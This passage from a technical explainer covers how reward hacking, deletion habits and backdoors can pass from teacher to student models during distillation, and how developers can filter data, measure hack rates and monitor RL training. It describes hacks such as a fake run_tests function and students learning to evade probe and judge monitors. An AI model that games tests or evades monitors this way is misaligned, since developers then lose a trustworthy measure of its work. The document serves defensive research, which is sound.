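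The effect may also depend heavily on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied students trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to them. The transfer was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and disappeared when all the weights were trained. The transfer also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt.

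Subliminal learning may therefore be less of a risk for a developer who trains all the weights. The student could still learn to game tests from reasoning that openly discusses how to satisfy them.

### Unsafe habits in filtered agent trajectories

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether an agent's habits can survive filtering. They mainly studied a tendency to delete things when a reversible action would do, but also preferences for particular commands that change file permissions. None of these traits is test-gaming, so the results show that filtering can fail for an agent's habits, but not that it fails for hacks.

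They fine-tuned a teacher based on Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks that called for deletion, then had it write 400 short plans for safe tasks such as generating a report. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word from a long list that included forms of "delete", "remove" and "clean". Across three training runs, the filter kept 64, 245 and 127 plans. They trained students on the remaining plans, then gave the students ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

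One comparison group of students learned from the plans of a teacher that had been trained on random harmless tasks. Another learned from a teacher trained on the original 150 tasks with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. In the multi-turn version, the agent could investigate before acting, and its actions took effect in a simulated environment.

| Student's teacher | Destructive action first, single turn | Destructive action first, multi-turn | Multi-turn runs ending in destruction |
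|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Deletion | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Part of the single-turn increase came from distillation in general, since even the harmless teacher's students chose more destructive actions. The multi-turn results are better evidence that the deletion habit itself transferred. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the deletion teacher's three single-turn students scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

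An AI auditor then checked the filtered plans for any hint of destruction and removed one of the 1,200. The average single-turn rate afterwards was 41.8%, no lower than before.

Dang and colleagues looked for what still distinguished the filtered plans from plans by the original model, and found three differences:

- **Style:** the deletion teacher's plans averaged roughly 9 to 14 words, compared with about 65 for the original model. A simple word-count classifier separated the two perfectly. But the comparison teachers wrote in the same short style, and their students didn't become destructive in the multi-turn version.
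- **Missing tasks:** the filter removed 39% to 84% of the plans and left only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 tasks represented. A student might learn something from which tasks are missing, even though every remaining plan is harmless. This can't be the only route, because larger models also passed on the habit when the filter kept most of their plans.
- **Choice of actions:** the teachers chose somewhat different tools even for safe tasks. However, the deletion teacher's surviving plans were more cautious than those of the teacher trained on reversible actions, so copying them should have made the student more cautious.

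They could not identify which difference, if any, passed on the habit. These students learned the habit from 64 to 245 examples, so Azarbal's 146 may be enough for some kind of hidden transfer.

The evidence for transfer between model families is weak. Qwen students of the Llama teacher chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of single-turn tasks, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen. This 9.3-point increase is smaller than the 15.2-point increase in Llama after distillation from the harmless teacher, so general effects of distillation might explain all of it.

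In one experiment, a teacher trained to be destructive mainly after a trigger phrase passed none of that behaviour to its students. A teacher that cheats only when stuck also has a conditional habit, and its honest solutions to problems it can solve may reveal little about that habit. But the teacher with the trigger phrase had learned its behaviour less strongly, which could also explain why the students didn't inherit it.

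### Sampled text and teacher probabilities

So far, the students have trained on text that the teacher wrote. A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. At each position, the two losses are

$$\text{sampled text: } -\log q(y_t) \qquad\qquad \text{teacher probabilities: } \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

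where p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, y_t is the token the teacher wrote, and the sum covers all possible tokens v.

Removing hacks affects these losses differently. Suppose that at the start of the bracket function, the teacher gives 3% probability to a token that leads to the special-cased program. The filter discards solutions that contain this token, so a student trained on sampled text never sees it there. A student trained on teacher probabilities still learns to give it 3%, even if it sees only solutions without hacks.

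In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods using a hidden behaviour called a backdoor, rather than hacking. They trained teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, then trained students on ordinary questions or number sequences that didn't demonstrate the backdoor.

The teachers refused almost every triggered request. Students trained on sampled text refused 1.72% of them on average, slightly less than the original models' 2.19%. Students trained on teacher probabilities refused 20.47% on average and up to 85.5% in one setting. The trigger in that setting consisted of words common in the training data, which probably made the behaviour easier to transfer.

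Another trait, knowledge of benchmark questions, passed to students through both methods. When the teacher had trained on questions from GPQA, a difficult science benchmark, its students' scores rose by an average of 3.2 points after training on its number sequences and 4.8 points after training on its answers to ordinary questions. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that this knowledge changes almost all of the teacher's output, whereas a backdoor is mostly invisible without its trigger.

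The number-sequence result is weaker than it looks. In a check on one small Qwen model, a teacher without the benchmark training also raised the GPQA score, leaving a difference of only 1.5 points. The difference was 8.9 points on ARC-Challenge, an easier science benchmark. Most of the experiments used a single training run.

If a teacher cheats only when stuck, its hacking is something like a backdoor, and sampled honest solutions might transfer little of it. A teacher that takes the tests into account on every problem has a broader trait, which sampled text is more likely to carry. The backdoor students were also trained on all their weights, which tends to prevent subliminal learning, so the low transfer rate for sampled text may not hold under LoRA.

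### Distillation on the student's own outputs

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solutions and the teacher scores every token. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, name Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the recent open-weight models trained this way. Each token gets the score

$$a_t = \log\frac{p(o_t \mid s_t)}{q(o_t \mid s_t)}$$

where o_t is the token the student wrote and s_t is everything before it. Training makes the token more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

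This objective doesn't depend on whether the solution passes any tests. If the student gives a 1% probability to a token that begins a hack, a teacher probability of 5% produces a score of about +1.6, and training encourages the hack. A teacher probability of 0.1% produces a score of about −2.3, and training discourages it. The teacher's tendency to hack therefore affects training on every solution the student writes.

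A developer could still run tests and discard hacked solutions before the update. With an honest teacher, this might be harmful, because the discarded solutions are the ones where the teacher's low probabilities would discourage the hack. Penalizing the hack instead would keep this signal.

Even a teacher that doesn't game tests may correct only the beginning of a student's hack. Yu and colleagues found that students trained on mathematics fell into repetitive loops, and that the teacher assigned each repetition a higher probability than the last. When the teacher continued the text from these loops, it kept repeating 93% of the time. The same could happen with a hack: once the student has written `if s == "()":`, even a teacher that doesn't game tests will probably continue with `return True`. Yu and colleagues did not study code or test-gaming, so this is only a plausible risk.

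### Why filtering worked in Countdown-Code

In Countdown-Code, removing the hacks before SFT kept hacking near zero, even after RLVR. The setup differed from Azarbal's in several ways:

| | Countdown-Code | Azarbal's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers found hacks | exact check | AI judge and reading by hand |
| Instruction to cheat during sampling | no | yes |
| Prompt during training | same as in sampling | system prompt deleted |
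| Hacks before removal | 1.2% of passing solutions | 28% of all solutions |
| Teacher | o4-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
| Students | Qwen and Llama models | GPT-4o-mini and other OpenAI models |
| Could honest solutions pass the visible tests? | yes | no |

The change of prompt probably matters most. When Azarbal and colleagues kept the system prompt in the training examples, hacking fell, even though the judge, the model and the hack rate before filtering were the same, so none of those three can explain the increase by itself. But keeping the prompt isn't quite the same as using an unprompted teacher, because the student also learns to resist a request to cheat.

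The low hack rate in Countdown-Code probably helped too. Since o4-mini seems to have cheated mainly when stuck, its honest traces may have contained little planning around the checker, though Khalifa and colleagues did not report how many discussed it. Subliminal learning would have been unlikely because the students came from a different model family, but they could still have learned openly stated plans.

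No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time in Countdown-Code. A useful test would be to tell o4-mini to pass at any cost, use the exact check to remove the hacks, delete the instruction, and train the same students on what remains. If hacking then rose during RLVR, the teacher's prompt would be enough to explain the difference.

### What to change when building the dataset

The simplest precaution is to sample solutions under the same prompt that the student will see in training. If the teacher needs an extra instruction, it should ask for a general solution and never for passing the tests by any means. Developers should also be careful about deleting other help from the prompt. For example, if the teacher sees the tests but the student doesn't, the training examples could include reasoning about tests that nothing in the student's prompt explains.

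The hack check should cover the reasoning as well as the code. If a problem has several honest solutions, the developer can choose one whose reasoning contains no plan to satisfy a wrong or suspicious test. At the 32% rate in Azarbal's data, three independent honest solutions would all include a stated intention to pass the tests only about 3% of the time. The check shouldn't reject every mention of tests, because good programmers run tests and think about why they fail.

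Recording the share of each problem's solutions that the filter removes is also useful. If the share is large, replacing the teacher or its prompt seems safer than training on the remainder. A small share doesn't prove the remainder is safe, since the larger models in Dang's experiments passed on the deletion habit even though the filter kept most of their plans.

In self-training, the teacher and student are the same model, so a developer can't choose a teacher from another family, but can resample the data from an earlier version of the model that hacks less. In distillation from a separate teacher that sometimes cheats, sampled text is a more cautious choice than the teacher's probabilities on problems with known exploits, because a filter can remove a hacked solution but not the probability the teacher gives to writing one.

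## Testing the student for inherited hacks

Hacks can get through every filter, and a student can learn part of the habit even from honest solutions, so a developer should also test the student. The best time is between SFT and RLVR, when replacing a contaminated student requires only another round of SFT.

### Measuring the hack rate

The developer samples solutions from the student, runs the visible tests, and looks for hacks among the solutions that pass:

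$$\text{hack rate} = \frac{\text{confirmed hacks that pass the visible tests}}{\text{all solutions that pass the visible tests}}$$

Khalifa and colleagues used this measure on HumanEval and LeetCode. They left out programs that failed the visible tests because those programs had neither solved the problem nor exploited the tests. If failures counted in the denominator, a model that failed every problem would have a hack rate of zero, which wouldn't show whether it games tests. Someone also has to read the code to exclude honest mistakes.

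Suppose two students each make 1,000 attempts and produce 8 hacks that pass, or 0.8% of attempts. The first student passes 400 times and the second only 40, so their hack rates among passing solutions are 2% and 20%. The second student is more worrying because hacks make up a larger share of the solutions that RLVR would reward.

The rate is hard to interpret without the same measurement on the model before SFT. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had rates of 3% and 4% before any training on Countdown-Code, and reached 38% and 41% after RLVR. Some of the initial 3% to 4% may be false positives from the AI monitor.

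The counts are useful alongside the rate, because the rate also rises when a student solves fewer problems honestly. Failed hacks are worth counting separately. A student that tries to overwrite a protected test file gets no reward, but the same attempt might succeed in an RLVR environment with weaker protection.

The test should use the prompts and tools planned for RLVR, with the loopholes left open. It should include problems that the student rarely solves, because a student that cheats only when stuck won't cheat on easy ones. Impossible tasks like those in ImpossibleBench make hacks easy to confirm, since almost every pass is a hack.

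### What a clean result can rule out

If the true hack rate is r, the chance of finding no hacks in n independent passing solutions is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no hacks in 1,000 passing solutions, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the test would find none 37% of the time.

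RLVR draws far more samples than this. In its coding experiments, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) samples 16 responses to each of 16 problems per training step, or 25,600 samples in 100 steps. A student that hacks in 0.1% of its samples would produce about 26 hacks in a run of this length even if training never raised that rate, and RLVR can reinforce each one. If the 0.1% applies only to passing solutions and one sample in five passes, the number is about 5.

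To be 95% confident that a run would contain fewer than one hack on average, the developer would need a hack-free sample about three times as large as the run, or roughly 77,000 responses here. *SimHack* sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems before training, about a million in total. But if none of the 1,024 responses to a problem were hacks, the hack rate on that problem could still be as high as 0.3%.

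The developer is also more likely to catch a rare habit by spreading the same number of samples over more problems. If a student hacks 10% of the time on 1% of problems and never on the rest, taking one sample from each of 1,000 problems would miss the habit 37% of the time. Taking twenty samples from each of 50 problems would miss it 64% of the time, usually because the 50 include none of the problems the student sometimes hacks.

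Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to extrapolate from a small test. For each prompt, they estimate the probability p that a response shows the behaviour and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest-scoring prompts, the fraction S(ψ) of prompts above a given score roughly follows

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

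The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to prompts rarer than any in the sample. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. For requests about dangerous substances, 72% of all forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% of all forecasts were too low.

These forecasts mostly used the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. A developer could do the same with a known hack, such as a line that makes the checker return True. But a student can write a hack in many ways, often after a long stretch of reasoning, so the probability of one example may be a poor guide to the total probability of hacking.

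### EleutherAI's early-warning method

EleutherAI tried to estimate the total using importance sampling. This technique draws samples from a distribution in which a rare event is common, then weights each sample by how likely it would have been under the original distribution. The method has five steps:

1. Make a copy of the student, called the donor, and fine-tune it on coding problems paired directly with exploits, with no reasoning in between.
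2. Let the donor reason and solve the problems. In EleutherAI's experiment it still produced exploits in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning usually revealed the intention.
3. Take the first few words of the donor's reasoning and place them at the start of the student's own reasoning.
4. Let the student continue from there, and check whether its solution is an exploit.
5. Weight each exploit by the student's probability of writing those opening words, divided by the donor's.

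For one problem with m attempts, the estimated exploit rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where yᵢ is the opening, p and q are its probabilities under the student and the donor, and Eᵢ is 1 if the attempt ended in an exploit and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the donor writes a certain opening 1% of the time and the student writes it once in a million attempts. The weight is 0.0001. If the student exploits the tests in 20% of the attempts that begin this way, the opening contributes 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.0001, or one in five million, which is how often the student would produce such a hack by itself. Ordinary sampling would need about five million attempts to find one, while sampling that starts from the donor's openings would need about 500.

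The donor starts as a copy of the student because the student should then still assign a high probability to the donor's reasoning. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor led to exploits 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for openings written by Claude. The student also assigned the donor's openings a far higher probability than Claude's.

EleutherAI tested the method on the GPT-OSS-20B model described earlier, as fine-tuning on exploits gradually taught it to hack. These are the estimated and directly measured exploit rates:

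| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were about 60 to 100,000 times too low. Later estimates exceeded 100%, which is possible because a few samples can have very large weights. The estimates became roughly accurate only once ordinary sampling could already find the exploits.

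The formula is correct on average only if the donor's openings cover the ways the student actually arrives at a hack. The exploit was usually explicit in the donor's openings, but the student's early exploits mostly looked accidental, so a low estimate doesn't show that a student is safe.

The trend in the estimates was more useful. For each type of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used the line's slope to predict whether the exploit rate would later exceed 10%. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a type that emerged had a higher score than one that didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

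| Prediction based on | First two checkpoints | First three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Openings from a copy of the student | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Openings from a donor in another model family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Openings written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Probability of example exploits, without reasoning | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The last row is a warning against relying on the probability of a single known hack.

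The perfect score came from only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative ones came from models trained on other data. As EleutherAI acknowledges, the task was therefore mostly to tell a model trained on exploits from models that weren't. All the training was SFT, so the result doesn't show that the method can predict hacking under RLVR. The overall estimate also fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose, so a developer can't infer much from a single change in the estimate.

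A developer who has filtered a teacher's solutions can use the rejected hacks as training data for the donor. The developer could then save several checkpoints during SFT to see whether the estimate is rising. This could warn of hacks similar to the rejected ones, but it might easily miss a kind of hack that nobody had noticed.

### Telling inheritance from discovery

A student that hacks during RLVR may have inherited the habit or discovered it. To find out which, a developer can train three copies of the same model:

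- **Contaminated:** SFT on the accepted solutions, including the hacks.
- **Cleaned:** SFT on the same data with the hacks replaced by honest solutions, to the same problems where possible and otherwise to problems of similar difficulty.
- **No SFT:** the model as it was before the SFT stage.

All three then go through RLVR with the same problems, problem order, reward, loopholes and number of steps. The developer compares how often they hack, when frequent hacking begins, and which hacks they use. *SimHack* defines the onset as the first step at which at least half of the samples are hacks.

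| Result under RLVR | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the contaminated student hacks | It inherited the habit from the hacks |
| All three hack, with similar onsets | RLVR leads to the hack without help from the SFT data |
| All three hack, but the contaminated student much earlier | The model can discover the hack, and the SFT data speeds this up |
| Both SFT students hack, but not the third | The cleaning missed some hacks, or something else in the SFT data encourages hacking |

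The developer could run this comparison as a pilot on copies of the student, then discard the copies. This is more sensitive than sampling because RLVR amplifies hacks that are too rare to find directly. In Countdown-Code, primed students learned to exploit the checker within 100 steps.

The form of the hack can provide further evidence. In Countdown-Code, the students with and without SFT hacked differently, but they were also different models. A better test would use a model that hacks with or without SFT, such as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and check whether contaminated data changes which hack it uses most. The developer could also train one copy on checker overrides and another on changed targets. If RLVR then amplified the hack each copy was trained on, that would be very strong evidence of inheritance.

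Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. *SimHack* ran each of eight training recipes ten times and used the median onset of hacking in five runs to predict the median in the other five. The average error was 23.5%, so a difference of that size between two students might be due to chance. Chance also affects whether a run hacks at all. If all ten contaminated runs hacked and six of the ten clean ones did, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

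### Steering RL Training

The clearest case of a model learning to hack without any deliberate training on hacks comes from *Steering RL Training*, in which Wong, Engels and Nanda gave Qwen3-4B 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. It didn't mention that the model could replace this function by defining its own, as in this invented example:

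```python
class Solution:
    def maxGoodNumber(self, nums):
        return 0                    # wrong

def run_tests():                    # replaces the real test function
    print("All tests passed!")
```

Before RLVR, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. A test of 1,000 samples would have found no such responses about 41% of the time. At 256 samples per step, one would appear about every four or five steps.

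Hacking became the model's main behavior after about 80 to 100 steps in every run without a countermeasure. After 200 steps, the model hacked on 79% of the held-out problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still defined its own test function. The evaluation varied the test function's name, so the model had learned more than to write `run_tests`. A model trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

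The model wrote many kinds of fake test function. Some returned immediately, some printed results without checking them, and others checked only a few hard-coded cases. Variety isn't a reliable sign that a model taught itself to hack rather than inheriting the habit. The Countdown-Code model without SFT taught itself, and it used the same method every time, which was to change the target.

It is also uncertain how much of Qwen3-4B's hacking was new. The researchers didn't train it on hacks, but the Qwen team had already post-trained it, possibly on data that included some. The same applies to any "no SFT" student that starts from a released model. Wong and colleagues list as an open question how behaviours seeded earlier in training differ from entirely new ones.

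In their 2026 experiments, which used ten runs of 400 steps per setting, every unmonitored run hacked on the hard problem set, where the model initially solved 20% of the problems. On an easier set, where it initially solved 49%, only 60% of the runs hacked, and those started about 70 steps later on average. On the hard set, even a clean student would always hack, so inheritance could show up only in when the hacking started or what form it took. The difference between students is easier to see on problems where clean students sometimes don't hack.

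### Retraining or continuing with a monitor

If the comparison suggests that the student inherited the hacks, the developer can filter the data again and repeat SFT, or continue to RLVR with a monitor that penalises hacks.

Cleaning the data was the best remedy in Countdown-Code. It requires a reliable check only once, whereas a penalty requires one throughout RLVR. The developer can also use the student's hacks to find examples that the first filter missed. If the student keeps overriding the checker, for instance, the developer can search the dataset for overrides, remove them, and retrain from the model as it was before SFT.

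If the search finds nothing, the habit may have come from the teacher's reasoning or the sampling prompt, and refiltering may not help. A student without the hack may still discover it during RLVR, as Qwen3-4B apparently did.

Continuing training with a penalty for hacks avoids another round of SFT and also covers hacks that the student discovers later. In Countdown-Code, increasing the penalty also reduced hacking on other tasks. The hack rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

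The penalty has to be large enough, however. Let R be the extra reward for passing, d the fraction of hacks that the monitor catches, and P the penalty. A hack earns less on average than an ordinary failure only if

$$P > \frac{R}{d}$$

In *Steering RL Training*, an undetected hack earned 3 more reward than a failure. One run used a monitor with 90% accuracy and a penalty of 3, so hacks still earned 0.3 more than failures on average, and hacking spread. A penalty of 4 would have removed this advantage as long as the monitor caught at least 75% of hacks. A larger penalty also does more harm when the monitor wrongly flags an honest solution.

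Monitors often get worse as the student trains against them. In the 2025 experiment, a penalty based on a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, prevented hacking in all three runs. But in 2026, Wong and colleagues found that students still hacked in most runs under simple penalties from a probe or an AI judge. The students learned to evade both monitors. For example, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with the judge.

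More runs and longer training may explain part of this change, as may differences in the probes' training data. Unlike the standard 2026 probe, the 2025 probe was trained on hacks from the same kind of problem. When the researchers trained a probe on hacks from earlier runs in the same environment, it suppressed hacking much better, although the model's activations still shifted in ways that evaded it in new runs. A developer who has found an inherited hack already has examples for training such a probe.

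Developers who continue training can also order the problems to delay hacking. *SimHack* learns from a few smaller runs, then simulates how hacking would spread under a planned recipe. Its predictions of the median onset of hacking were off by 11.3% on average, better than predictions from five real runs. Four problem orderings chosen with its help delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orderings, which leaves more time for honest training before the developer has to stop.

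Retraining seems the better first choice when the developer has the SFT data and can identify the hacks in it, because RLVR is likely to cost more and the monitor may fail partway through. The developer still needs to close known loopholes and watch for new hacks during RLVR. When the student is built on someone else's released model and the SFT data is unavailable, those precautions may be the only practical option.
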